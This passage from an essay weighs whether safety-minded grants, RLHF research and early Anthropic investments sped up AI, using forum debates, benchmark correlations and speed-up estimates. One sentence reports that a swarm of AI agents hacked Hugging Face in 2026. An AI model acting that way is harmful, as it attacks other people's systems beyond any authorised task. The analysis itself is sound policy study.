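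Four votes out of six was the smallest possible majority. If a supporter of Altman had held Toner's seat, the vote would have been tied. So the seat that Open Philanthropy had paid for, or at least the one that Karnofsky left open, helped decide the board's attempt to use OpenAI's unusual structure to remove Altman.

The attempt failed. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Developments in the Law*, OpenAI had given its board unusually wide discretion to counter the pressure for profit. The directors therefore had formal authority to dismiss Altman. But most of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and many of them had a financial interest in the for-profit company. The board took him back after four days. Toner officially left on 29 November, according to LittleSis, and Altman later rejoined the board.

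Musk similarly could not keep OpenAI to the mission he thought he was funding, even though he had given more than Open Philanthropy and had been a director from the start. At the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyer argued that Musk had placed no restrictions on his donations, and the jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Open Philanthropy also gave its grant for general support, so it relied on the goodwill of people at OpenAI for influence and had little leverage when they disagreed.

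The $30 million grant gave Open Philanthropy about four years of regular access to a leading lab's management and may have let it influence the choice of one later director. The effects of that access are unknown. The board's 2023 vote to remove Altman could have changed the company's direction, but because it failed, Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors most concerned about safety, lost their seats, and Altman ended up in a stronger position than before.

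In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, as the non-profit is now called, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security across the company. Christiano was one of the people named in the 2017 disclosures. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would also sit on the company's board, but the foundation says he is only a non-voting observer there. His work on alignment at OpenAI and later for the American government is enough to explain the appointment, so there is little reason to credit the grant.

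### The dispute over the grant

The grant's defenders mostly cite the influence it gave Open Philanthropy over OpenAI. In the discussion under Remmelt's list in July 2023, Ryan Greenblatt called it "quite likely the best grant" that Open Philanthropy had made. He thought the board seat had made OpenAI notably easier to influence, and cited the lab's growing attention to alignment as one result. Nick Laing replied that both Greenblatt and the funder had left out what might be the most important downside, the chance that the money had sped up a dangerous race. He wrote that even a contribution of 0.001 percent could make the grant strongly harmful overall. Greenblatt answered with his hypothetical trade, which weighed that speed-up against a 5 percent stronger focus on alignment.

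A speed-up of 0.001 percent over ten years is about 53 minutes. At the illustrative rate of risk, losing that time adds 0.0002 percentage points, or 1 in 500,000, to the chance of a catastrophe. A speed-up that small would make the grant strongly harmful only if the benefits were almost nil, and Laing conceded that Greenblatt had a good argument. Laing's later figure of 0.1 percent is more serious. It comes to a little under four days, close to the lower of the two estimates from OpenAI's accounts, and adds 0.02 percentage points. Greenblatt expected a speed-up far above 0.001 percent, though he attributed little of it to the money.

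Whether the influence justified 0.02 points of added risk depends on how much of the danger comes from OpenAI. If the total risk of catastrophe is 10 percent and OpenAI accounts for a quarter of it, the grant would break even if it made OpenAI's share of the risk 1 percent smaller. That is a small effect to expect from four years on the board of a young lab. If the speed-up was three weeks, the reduction would have to be about 5 percent, which is much harder to believe, particularly since the effect would have to last until OpenAI's systems became dangerous.

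OpenAI announced that same day that it would devote 20 percent of its computing power to alignment over the next four years, and a commenter in the thread took this as proof that the grant had worked. That evidence now looks weaker. Another commenter pointed out in November that the promise covered 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had already secured, and that the computing power used for training was growing about 4.2-fold a year. If OpenAI's total grew at that pace, the promised amount would be less than a tenth of 1 percent of the lab's computing power after four years. The size of the promise hardly mattered in the end, because OpenAI disbanded the team in charge of the work in May 2024.

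The dispute became angrier that year. Stephen Fowler argued on LessWrong that OpenAI was plainly putting capabilities ahead of safety and that anyone could have foreseen it, since companies and people rarely turn down enormous profits. He wrote that nobody involved in the grant should have any part in future decisions about AI safety. He listed several harms: the board had failed to remove Altman, the partnership had given OpenAI an undeserved reputation for safety and led people to take jobs there, and the money might have brought powerful AI closer. Fowler estimated that $30 million could instead have supported an organisation the size of MIRI for about ten years.

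Buck Shlegeris, the head of the non-profit Redwood Research, replied that Open Philanthropy had not made the grant in order to help OpenAI go faster. He added that showing OpenAI was harmful would not be enough to show that the grant was harmful. He also argued that the failure of the board seat could not have been obvious in advance. Prediction market prices in November 2023 had implied that Altman might well not return, and if he had not, Fowler would presumably have counted the seat as a success. Fowler said this last argument had shifted his view slightly.

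Shlegeris was right about the main purpose of the grant, but another commenter noticed a weakness in his reply. Open Philanthropy had also written that general support for OpenAI was probably good in itself, which is hard to reconcile with the view that speeding up OpenAI was a harm to accept in exchange for a board seat. Fowler treated the outcome as more predictable than it was, because OpenAI was still a non-profit in 2017 and its commercial pressures were much weaker than they became after Microsoft's investment. His strongest point is about the grant's terms, because a funder that expected OpenAI to become extraordinarily powerful, and that knew how power and money change organisations, could have asked for a seat that would outlast one person's conflict of interest. One commenter thought that paying for the seat had been defensible and that the main mistake was losing it.

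In another reply to Fowler, a commenter argued that people notice a large grant that turns out badly but seldom notice the good grants a funder never makes. If a failed grant can end a career and inaction goes unpunished, funders will learn to hold back. The commenter was unsure whether the OpenAI grant had been a good idea, but thought Open Philanthropy's real fault in recent years was taking too few risks.

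The grant's two main defenders, Greenblatt and Shlegeris, work at Redwood Research. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Open Philanthropy helped to start Redwood and still finances it. This connection is a reason to check their arguments carefully, though both have criticised OpenAI in public.

### Karnofsky's own verdict

In January 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Karnofsky how he thought about grants that might do harm, and mentioned OpenAI. In Patel's transcript, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Karnofsky did not accept that the grant had done more harm than good, though he added "but I don't know". He agreed that faster AI progress leaves people less time to prepare, and that this is bad, all else equal. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and probably cared more about the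 risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He also said that much of the grant "was not just about boosting them", because it gave Open Philanthropy a part in the lab's early decisions.

People often quote the sentence in which Karnofsky ranked the grant, but it makes little sense as written. The error is in Patel's transcript, which forum users copied accurately. In it, Karnofsky denies that the grant was "one of the better grants we've made" and then adds "not one of the worse ones". He may have meant that it was neither among the best nor among the worst. More probably, he said that he saw it as one of the better ones, and the transcriber misheard him. His next sentence begins "But certainly" and admits that other grants had not worked out, which follows naturally only if he had just rated this one favourably. Laing read the passage as a sign of great uncertainty.

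Karnofsky also told Patel that before a big decision, Open Philanthropy often tries very hard to understand what might go wrong, and that it is somewhat conservative about possible harm. It may well have done this privately in 2017. Nothing it published about the grant shows that it considered whether the grant might speed up AI, though by 2023 Karnofsky readily called a speed-up a cost. He gave the interview ten months before the board tried to remove Altman, so he reached his verdict without knowing how the seat would be lost.

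Karnofsky does not appear to have published a longer assessment since then. He now works at Anthropic. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer* notes that he has listed 39 safety projects he would like to see. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, has since helped OpenAI in another way, through its grants to Redwood Research. After a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July 2026, Redwood was one of two outside groups that OpenAI called in to help.

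## Training from human feedback: safety research that improved products

Training from human feedback (RLHF) is the strongest example of safety research that may have sped up AI. Researchers who worried that powerful AI would pursue the wrong goals developed the method at OpenAI from 2017 onwards, and the company used it to make ChatGPT in 2022. Its effect is easier to trace than that of Open Philanthropy's $30 million, which went into OpenAI's general budget and so can't be connected to a particular advance.

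### How the method works

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical score called the reward. This works well for video games whose rules define a score, but badly for many useful tasks, because people can recognise a good summary or a clean table far more easily than they can write a formula for one. A program trained on a poor formula may score well while doing something nobody wanted.

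Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, connected their work to this danger and cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The team came from OpenAI and DeepMind, and included Shane Legg, whose 2009 lecture had warned about AI. Their version of RLHF replaces the formula with people's judgements, in three steps that repeat:

1. A person watches two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
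2. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score.
3. The first program trains by reinforcement learning to earn high scores from the reward model. Its new behaviour supplies new clips.

If two clips have total scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

P = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance, and a lead of one point means 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's choices as closely as possible.

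The reward model saves labour because it can score everything a program does over thousands of hours of practice, which nobody could watch in full. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1 percent of the program's interactions, and they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of feedback.

### From backflips to ChatGPT

Christiano wanted to try language models next, but a mid-2017 prototype did not look promising enough to scale up. In 2018 his colleague Geoffrey Irving started a larger team. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reported the team's first results, using OpenAI's GPT-2. Trained on 5,000 human comparisons, GPT-2 could continue a story in a chosen style, and people preferred its text to the original model's 86 percent of the time. It did less well at summarizing articles. Even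 after 60,000 comparisons, it mostly copied whole sentences, perhaps because some raters used copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, got much better summaries by using larger models and working more closely with the human judges. Their smaller model trained on human feedback had 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times larger trained only to imitate human summaries. The team wrote that longer-term concerns about misaligned AI partly motivated the work. Christiano thought the method now looked ready for products, and some of his team began applying it to them.

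In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used human feedback to turn GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them (supervised training). The contractors then ranked several answers to the same request. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then trained GPT-3 to give answers that the reward model scored highly. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 percent of the time.

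The reinforcement learning took less than 2 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues, including Christiano, concluded that RLHF had done more to make the models helpful than a hundredfold increase in size. They wrote that, at least for OpenAI's customers, spending more on this kind of training was a better use of money than building larger models. Months before ChatGPT, researchers on OpenAI's alignment team had published strong evidence that their method was commercially valuable.

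InstructGPT was also safer in some ways. On tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, it invented facts 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. But it also usually followed harmful instructions, and it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when researchers asked for it. It did slightly worse than GPT-3 on some standard language tests. RLHF made the model easier to direct without giving it much new knowledge, so any large speed-up had to come indirectly, through the customers and investors that a more useful product attracts.

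OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, having trained it with the same methods as InstructGPT apart from small changes in data collection. Human trainers wrote sample conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant.

### The quarrel over ChatGPT's effect

In January 2023 Christiano published his defence of his work on RLHF, writing that it was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". Oliver Habryka was baffled, because ChatGPT had just become the most successful AI product to date. He guessed that ChatGPT alone, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value, was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research. He attributed at least half of that to RLHF.

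Christiano thought the $10 billion figure was wildly high until Habryka explained that he put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including large companies' internal spending. Christiano was willing to accept $10 billion as 2 to 5 percent of that total. He estimated that 2 to 5 percent more investment would bring powerful AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year.

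He did not show his working, but a simple check gives a similar answer. If progress were proportional to spending, a year with 2 to 5 percent more money would produce an extra 7 to 18 days' worth of progress. Extra money has diminishing returns because many people are already working on the same problems. If that halves the gain, it falls to 4 to 9 days. Christiano settled on one to four weeks for the ChatGPT release as a whole, including effects other than money.

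Habryka replied that the new money was aimed more directly at general AI than most AI spending, much of which pays for applications. He guessed that each dollar did three to five times as much to speed up powerful AI, which would raise the estimated speedup from 1–2 weeks to 3–10. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to competition between labs, and including that brought his estimate to 8–16 weeks.

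| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment due to ChatGPT | $10 billion, or 2 to 5 percent | $10 billion, or 2 to 5 percent |
| Speed-up from that money | 1 to 2 weeks | 3 to 10 weeks, with his multiplier |
| Speed-up from the ChatGPT release as a whole | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Part due to safety researchers' work | "a few days" for his own work on RLHF and early language models | at least half, or 4 to 8 weeks |

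Christiano estimated the effect of his own work in a footnote he added long after publishing the post. He guessed that he was among the hundred people who did most to speed up AI between 2017 and 2020, though not among the top ten, and that he had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent. If the figure was three tenths, that would be a little over four days across the four years.

The $10 billion is the least certain number in the exchange. Habryka reasoned that AI investment varies by about 50 percent from year to year and that successful products explain about half of that variation. Products would then explain $50 billion to $125 billion, and ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8 to 20 percent of that. Another commenter thought his total was much too high, because four large companies investing $50 billion each would each have to hire about 55,000 people, when each employed only 100,000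 to 200,000.

A smaller estimate of total AI investment would not clearly help either side. If the total were $100 billion, an extra $10 billion would be 10 percent of it and would speed up AI more. But ChatGPT would then have to account for 40 percent of everything Habryka attributed to products, which makes the $10 billion figure harder to believe. He said even 40 percent would not seem crazy to him. In February, after analysts estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

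### How much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF

Habryka was wrong to call RLHF approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. AIwire (2022) reported that OpenAI had built ChatGPT on its newer GPT-3.5 series, which had learned from both text and computer code. Christiano thought that the stronger underlying model mattered, but less than how OpenAI presented it. Earlier models were mainly tools for developers, whereas ChatGPT was a conversational assistant that anyone could try free on a web page. OpenAI's staff did not expect a sensation. According to Heaven, in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, they saw ChatGPT as a more polished version of a "two-year-old technology".

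The InstructGPT results do not support Christiano's further claim that imitation, the supervised stage of training, works "nearly as well" as RLHF. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers 73 percent of the time over those of a model of the same size that had only supervised training.

The formula behind the reward model converts win rates into point leads, which can be used to estimate how much each stage of training contributed. InstructGPT's 85 percent win rate over plain GPT-3 corresponds to a lead of 1.7 points, and its 73 percent win rate over the supervised model to a lead of 1.0. On that scale, reinforcement learning supplied nearly 60 percent of the improvement and supervised training the rest. The split is approximate because the study's win rates do not all fit on one scale. InstructGPT's win rate was slightly lower against GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt than against the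 supervised model, even though the supervised model ranked higher than the prompted GPT-3.

Another comparison is between two of OpenAI's commercial models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*, the first used supervised training, while the second, released in the same week as ChatGPT, used RLHF. Christiano had seen direct comparisons that suggested "real but modest" differences between them. One commenter had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive at dialogue and thought ChatGPT was plainly better on the day it came out. Neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF, since OpenAI may have trained the newer models on different data, and ChatGPT seemed able to keep track of longer conversations.

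In February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine. The chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, became notorious for hostile replies. Relying on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, Habryka cited it as evidence that a chatbot trained that way was not commercially viable. Another participant answered that Microsoft had simply trained it badly. Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, which were trained without RLHF, did not.

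If Habryka was right about Sydney, RLHF's main commercial value would be preventing embarrassing answers, as another commenter suspected. The InstructGPT study gives little support for this. Its raters judged the model with only supervised training to be the least toxic, though they also liked its answers least.

RLHF therefore contributed much more to ChatGPT's success than Christiano allowed, but supervised training, a better underlying model and a free web page also contributed. A reasonable guess is that RLHF accounted for a quarter to a half of that success. If ChatGPT's release brought powerful AI forward by four weeks, which is the top of Christiano's range and half the bottom of Habryka's, RLHF's share would be one to two weeks. At the illustrative rate of risk, the research would have to reduce risk by 0.04 to 0.08 percentage points to offset that speedup.

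### Whether others would have built it

That speed-up could be much smaller if others would have developed RLHF anyway. Christiano was sure that someone would have done so once it mattered commercially. He pointed to John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. Habryka counted Schulman among the safety-motivated people who might have been talked out of developing RLHF. He added that the only other capabilities-focused lab with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. But DeepMind had used RLHF for a research chatbot, Sparrow, by September 2022, though Irving, who had moved there from OpenAI, helped to lead that work.

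The published research mostly supports Christiano. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that others had already considered the basic approach, citing ten earlier papers on reinforcement learning from people's ratings or rankings. Their contribution was to make it work with large neural networks on much harder tasks. Ziegler and colleagues mentioned another group that was using human ratings in 2019 to train a model to write summaries. Others would have kept working on the idea without OpenAI's safety researchers. But nobody else had spent five years making it reliable, so a good version might have come a year or two later.

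Companies had other cheap ways to improve their models. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques that developers apply after the main training, such as letting a model use a web browser or choosing the best of several answers. Most of the techniques improved test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and those that needed further training typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. Without RLHF, companies would have relied more on methods like these.

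If others would have developed RLHF anyway, the early work also did less for safety. Christiano's main argument for starting early was that researchers have to solve simple alignment problems before they can study harder ones. He wanted to move on to methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge a difficult question. These methods need the same ingredients as RLHF. But he admitted that most of the follow-up work had failed on GPT-3. He had expected methods like debate to become interesting with models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need.

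Christiano therefore thought the best argument that his work hadn't mattered was that he could have waited for others to build RLHF and meanwhile studied approaches that worked on small models. That argument weakens his defence more than the $10 billion Habryka cited. Even a small harm, such as speeding up AI by a few days, needs a benefit to justify it, and much of the benefit Christiano had hoped for arrived years late.

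Christiano thought there was a stronger case that safety-minded people had done harm by helping to train language models in the first place. Irving's team had to build much of its own infrastructure for large language models while OpenAI was developing GPT-2. That is capabilities work even when its purpose is safety, and Christiano's estimate of a few days includes it.

### The overhang argument

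Christiano also defended RLHF with his overhang argument, that holding back progress early makes it come in a rush later. He applied the argument to spending as well as techniques, and thought it would be much better if the first AI able to transform society needed a $10 billion training run rather than a $1 billion one. Companies that have spent little can suddenly spend ten times as much, unlike companies already spending close to their limit.

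He expected most of the effective safety work to happen late, when AI systems were close to being dangerous, so a delay could do harm if it added time early and removed time late. Suppose holding back RLHF would have added six weeks before 2023 and removed two weeks just before powerful AI. Powerful AI would still be delayed by four weeks, but if one late week is as useful to safety researchers as three early ones, they would have gained nothing.

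Christiano claimed only that such effects cancel most of the benefit of a delay. He also thought that if ChatGPT had not shown people how capable language models were, GPT-4 probably would have. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, fifteen weeks after ChatGPT, which would have left little time for an overhang of hidden progress to build up. If he was right, both ChatGPT's harm and the danger of waiting were modest.

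*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also starts from the value of working with advanced systems, and argues for slower progress. If development goes twice as fast, stronger AI replaces each generation in half the time, so researchers have half as long to use that generation for safety work. They therefore know less about safety at every level of capability. Christiano could accept all of this, because he worried that an early delay would make AI pass through the later levels faster. The disagreement is about whether a delay would have that effect.

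*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models the final period before AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, a lab that pauses capabilities work reaches each later capability level with more computing power, a kind of overhang, but also with more safety knowledge, since safety research can continue during the pause. This supports slowing down late in AI's development more than it supports holding back RLHF in 2018, when there were few safety researchers to use the extra time.

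The late period may also be less productive than Christiano hoped. He expected AI systems to help with safety research, but they may help capabilities research more. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), safety research may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure. If so, early weeks would be worth more than he assumed. One commenter on his post said they would trust an AI system's help with alignment less the more advanced it was, and that advanced AI would also help reckless people.

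The overhang argument makes RLHF's speed-up seem less harmful, but it applies to any early capabilities work, including work with no safety purpose, so it cannot show that developing RLHF was a good use of safety researchers' time.

### How closely safety research tracks capability

RLHF might be an unusual case. A team led by the non-profit Center for AI Safety tested how far progress on safety could be separated from AI progress in general (Ren, Basart and colleagues, *Safetywashing*, 2024). They collected the results of 26 chat models on twelve benchmarks (standard tests) of abilities such as mathematics and reasoning, and combined them into a single capabilities score, which captured 71 percent of the variation between the models. Then they measured how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking on this score.

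A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The ability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with ability about as strongly measures little besides ability. In the table, a higher score always means a safer model.

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
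|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena) | 0.79 and 0.62 |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Hard questions used in research on supervising superhuman AI | 0.78 and 0.89 |
| Matching confidence to accuracy (calibration error) | 0.20 |
| Resisting prompts designed to get round safeguards | −0.28 to −0.43 |
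| Not repeating the user's own opinion back | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked general capability. The top row is closest to RLHF, which trains models to give answers that people prefer. A company could improve its score there by building a larger model and present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They warn that researchers may also describe capabilities work as safety work to win grants, which is a direct danger for safety funders.

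The figures show that more capable models do better on many safety tests. They don't show whether safety research makes models more capable, so they don't measure spillover. They are more useful for choosing what to fund. If a safety score rises whenever models get larger, companies will raise it anyway, and a grant to improve it adds little. A grant can add more on the tests in the bottom rows, where more capable models did no better or did worse. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the correlations may have changed since. The study found that some older tests of resistance to misleading text had come to track capability, though they may once have measured something distinct.

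More recently, *Expert Survey* (2025) raised the possibility of spillover from research on predicting when AI will gain new abilities, but did not measure it. Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn have both funded work in this area. One respondent worried that advances in potentially dangerous capabilities could offset the research's benefits for safety. This is one person's opinion, but it concerns work that looks much less like product development than RLHF does.

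*From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that alignment problems may hold back capabilities, because companies cannot make good use of unsafe or uncontrollable systems in products or automated research. If so, solving those problems would speed up AI, much as RLHF did for chatbots, and the most successful safety research could speed it up the most. But companies would have strong reasons to pay for that research themselves, so a safety funder would add more by funding work on dangers that do not stop a product from selling.

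## The first investments in Anthropic

Several people who built RLHF and GPT-3 at OpenAI left to start Anthropic in early 2021. Funders who feared AI helped pay for the new lab, as they had for OpenAI, but this time they bought shares. They could therefore hope for not only influence but also a financial return, which they could spend on safety.

### Two rounds of funding

Anthropic (2021) announced its first large funding round, the Series A, on 28 May 2021. The round raised $124 million and valued the company at $674 million, including the new money. Jaan Tallinn led the round. The other named investors were Dustin Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, James McClave and a non-profit called the Center for Emerging Risk Research. According to Remmelt Ellen, who compiled the 2023 list of help given to labs, Holden Karnofsky advised Moskovitz to invest. Karnofsky's wife,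 Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president, and her brother Dario is its chief executive.

Anthropic raised $580 million in its Series B in the spring of 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of FTX and a prominent effective altruist, led the round. FTX paid $500 million, or 86 percent of the total, for non-voting shares. Tallinn invested again, alongside two of Bankman-Fried's colleagues.

The founders said they were putting safety first. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that the founders had left OpenAI partly because they thought it was not focused enough on safety. They also meant to compete. One of those who left told the journalist Karen Hao that they felt "on a clock", because each generation of frontier models cost more to train and a late starter might never catch up. Dario Amodei said in the Series A announcement that Anthropic wanted to make the research advances needed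 for "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy them, though it would concentrate on research at first.

A year later Anthropic, by then about 40 people, planned to spend the Series B on infrastructure for studying the safety of very large models. It had found that some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, so it argued that researchers had to study safety on large models. If that is right, a safety lab has to build large models and needs far more money than a university department.

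### Tallinn's policy

Tallinn said in 2024 on Steve Hsu's podcast, Manifold, that he invests to displace indifferent investors and to have a voice in the companies. His main constraint is that he must not accelerate them, so he is "always like a small investor". In 2025 he added that his policy is to spend the proceeds on AI safety.

The Series A does not fit the constraint well. Tallinn had owned only about 1 percent of DeepMind, but he was the lead investor in Anthropic's round. A lead investor normally negotiates the terms, and their name helps attract other investors. Anthropic did not disclose how much of the $124 million came from Tallinn, so he may have invested a modest sum, but his role as lead meant he was not a minor backer.

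Tallinn also turned down a board seat, the most direct way of having a voice, because he thought it would conflict with his work at the Future of Life Institute. Instead he argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who worked at Open Philanthropy, and who joined the board and left in about 2024. In 2026 Tallinn told Hsu that each stakeholder had less of a voice as the board grew, and that events moved too fast for someone who lived elsewhere to follow. He did not think he could make any of the companies do something it did not want to do.

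Tallinn concluded in 2023 that "Plan A failed," after neither Anthropic nor the other labs he had funded signed a Future of Life Institute letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the company's policy was not to sign petitions. Tallinn complained of a "dissonance" between the labs' private concern and their public reluctance to act on it.

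Safety-minded investors displaced those indifferent to safety only briefly. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion in a round led by four investment firms, according to NDTV. The entire Series A was 0.2 percent of that. A frontier lab needs so much money that safety-minded investors cannot keep the others out for long. Displaced investors also keep their money, so a venture fund that missed Anthropic's Series A could put the same sum into another AI company.

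### Whether other investors would have paid

In 2025 Ellen published a long criticism of Anthropic's founders and the wealthy donors who had backed them, saying the founders had been "moderate accelerationists" from the start. Tallinn replied that his critics usually assumed, wrongly, that AI would have come much more slowly without his money. He wrote that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds, and that in most of the alternative histories he could imagine, venture capital funded Anthropic from the beginning.

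The two other reasons he gave for investing were that he donates more as his wealth grows and that the world needs his donations more if AI progresses quickly. By this reasoning, shares in an AI company work like insurance, because they gain the most value when the danger is closest.

Ellen thought that Anthropic would have found it harder to get started without Tallinn and Moskovitz, particularly if other people worried about AI had also refused to support it. Tallinn was certain that it would have raised as much money without them, perhaps at a higher valuation. He thought the founders preferred investors like him because they did not want venture capitalists' profit motive to shape their early strategy. Ellen accepted much of this, and agreed that Anthropic could probably have found a few hundred million dollars elsewhere.

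That concession applies better to the Series A than to FTX's investment. Bankman-Fried's round was nearly five times as large. It came to $14.5 million per employee for a company with no product, seven months before ChatGPT made such investments fashionable. Few other investors would have paid $500 million for non-voting shares. But Google had invested $300 million by early 2023, so a partial replacement for FTX's money was probably less than a year away.

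A rough estimate of the speed-up can use the same illustrative figures as for DeepMind and OpenAI, in which the lab accounts for a tenth of all progress and each lost year adds two points of risk. If Anthropic would have needed three more months to raise its Series A elsewhere, the safety-minded investors brought powerful AI forward by about nine days. If it would have needed ten months to replace FTX's investment, that investment brought powerful AI forward by about a month. To offset the risk they added, the Series A investment had to reduce risk by about 0.05 points and FTX's by about 0.17.

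A tenth is a high estimate, because the company released no product until 2023 and many of its researchers would otherwise have kept speeding up OpenAI. But these figures leave out the harm from fiercer competition, which may well outweigh the lost days. Tallinn was worried about this competition when he called the new company "proliferation".

### Recruitment and silence

The safety-minded investors gave Anthropic their endorsement as well as cash, and a venture fund could have matched only the cash. When Anthropic announced the Series A, Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) described the founders' aim of building reliable AI and added that "some big names are trusting them to do it". One critic of the investments argued in 2025 that most of Anthropic's early staff had joined because safety people seemed to approve of it, and that a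 very large part of the company's value therefore depended on this approval.

Tallinn thought "aligned" investors had plausibly helped with early recruiting, though he was not sure. His later remarks to Hsu support the critic. He said that lab leaders who acknowledge the danger have more legitimacy with their staff, and he took the billions Mark Zuckerberg had to spend on talent as some evidence that dismissing the danger is expensive. If researchers care that much about what their leaders believe, they probably also notice who has backed the company. However, nobody has surveyed Anthropic's first employees about this, and many had worked with the founders at OpenAI and did not need an investor to vouch for the founders.

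In reply to someone who had suggested investing and then criticising the company openly, the critic also argued that investing would keep people quiet. A shareholder who attacks a company risks being excluded from its next funding round. Regulation that slows a lab down also lowers the value of its shares, so an investor who campaigns for such rules loses money if the campaign succeeds.

Tallinn has done roughly that. He told Semafor that Anthropic was "dealing with dangerous stuff" and that he was not sure anyone should be. He called on governments to limit the computing power used to train new models, and he has supported both Future of Life Institute open letters on slowing AI. The critic conceded that at least one investor in Anthropic had plausibly made the right choice, but thought the vast majority of investors had done nothing to counteract these pressures.

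Ellen proposed that Tallinn publish his concerns about a company before investing in it, so that engineers considering jobs there could read them. This would take little effort, and it would weaken the endorsement while still letting him own shares. Tallinn agreed that an investment can look like approval. That had made him hesitate at the time, and he had discussed it with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Even so, when he tried to imagine a world in which he had declined to invest, it did not seem obviously better.

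### Wei Dai's refusal

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI risk, declined an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first round. He did not want to signal that starting another lab was a good idea, or that its leaders were likely to be careful enough. He based his opinion of Dario Amodei's views on safety on a private document, *The Big Blob of Compute*, whose ideas Amodei has since discussed in public interviews. Dai did not mention his refusal until 2023 because he thought it would be bad manners to discuss a private document openly.

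Anthropic had invited some effective altruists and members of the LessWrong community to invest. Dai considered whether it wanted them to hold it to account. As he remembered the offer, however, they would have invested through a separate company holding their shares, and its manager, who was not known for worrying about AI, would have cast all the votes. Anthropic explained that start-ups commonly do this. Dai believed that, but he knew of arrangements that let small investors vote, and he concluded that Anthropic mainly wanted the invitees' implicit endorsement.

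Such arrangements are so common that they are weak evidence of Anthropic's motives, but they do show that a small investor would have had no formal voice. Tallinn's policy of remaining a small investor while still having a voice could work only for someone as well known as he is.

Dai also feared that owning shares would bias him in Anthropic's favour. When someone asked whether he regretted missing a return of about 350 times, he said he did not. He found it hard to identify people or projects to fund that he was confident would not do more harm than good. For example, when MIRI was trying to build safe AI itself, he thought it should be campaigning for a pause. Now that it does, he worries that it is too confident that AI will turn against people, and that this could cause a backlash if alignment proves fairly easy. He had often regretted his past attempts to direct money, and thought their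 overall effect was unclear or even negative.

This applies sign uncertainty to giving as well as investing. Someone who doubts that donations do good has little reason to buy shares in a dangerous company to donate the profits. But Dai set an unusually strict test. He wanted to be confident that a grant would do no net harm, and to share enough of the recipients' views to trust their strategy. A funder who judges grants by their expected value would accept many that he would refuse.

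### One investor and many

Tallinn conceded that his critics had a fair point about policies. Even if one investor's refusal changes nothing, a shared habit of investing may change a great deal, much as Conjecture argued that small accelerations add up.

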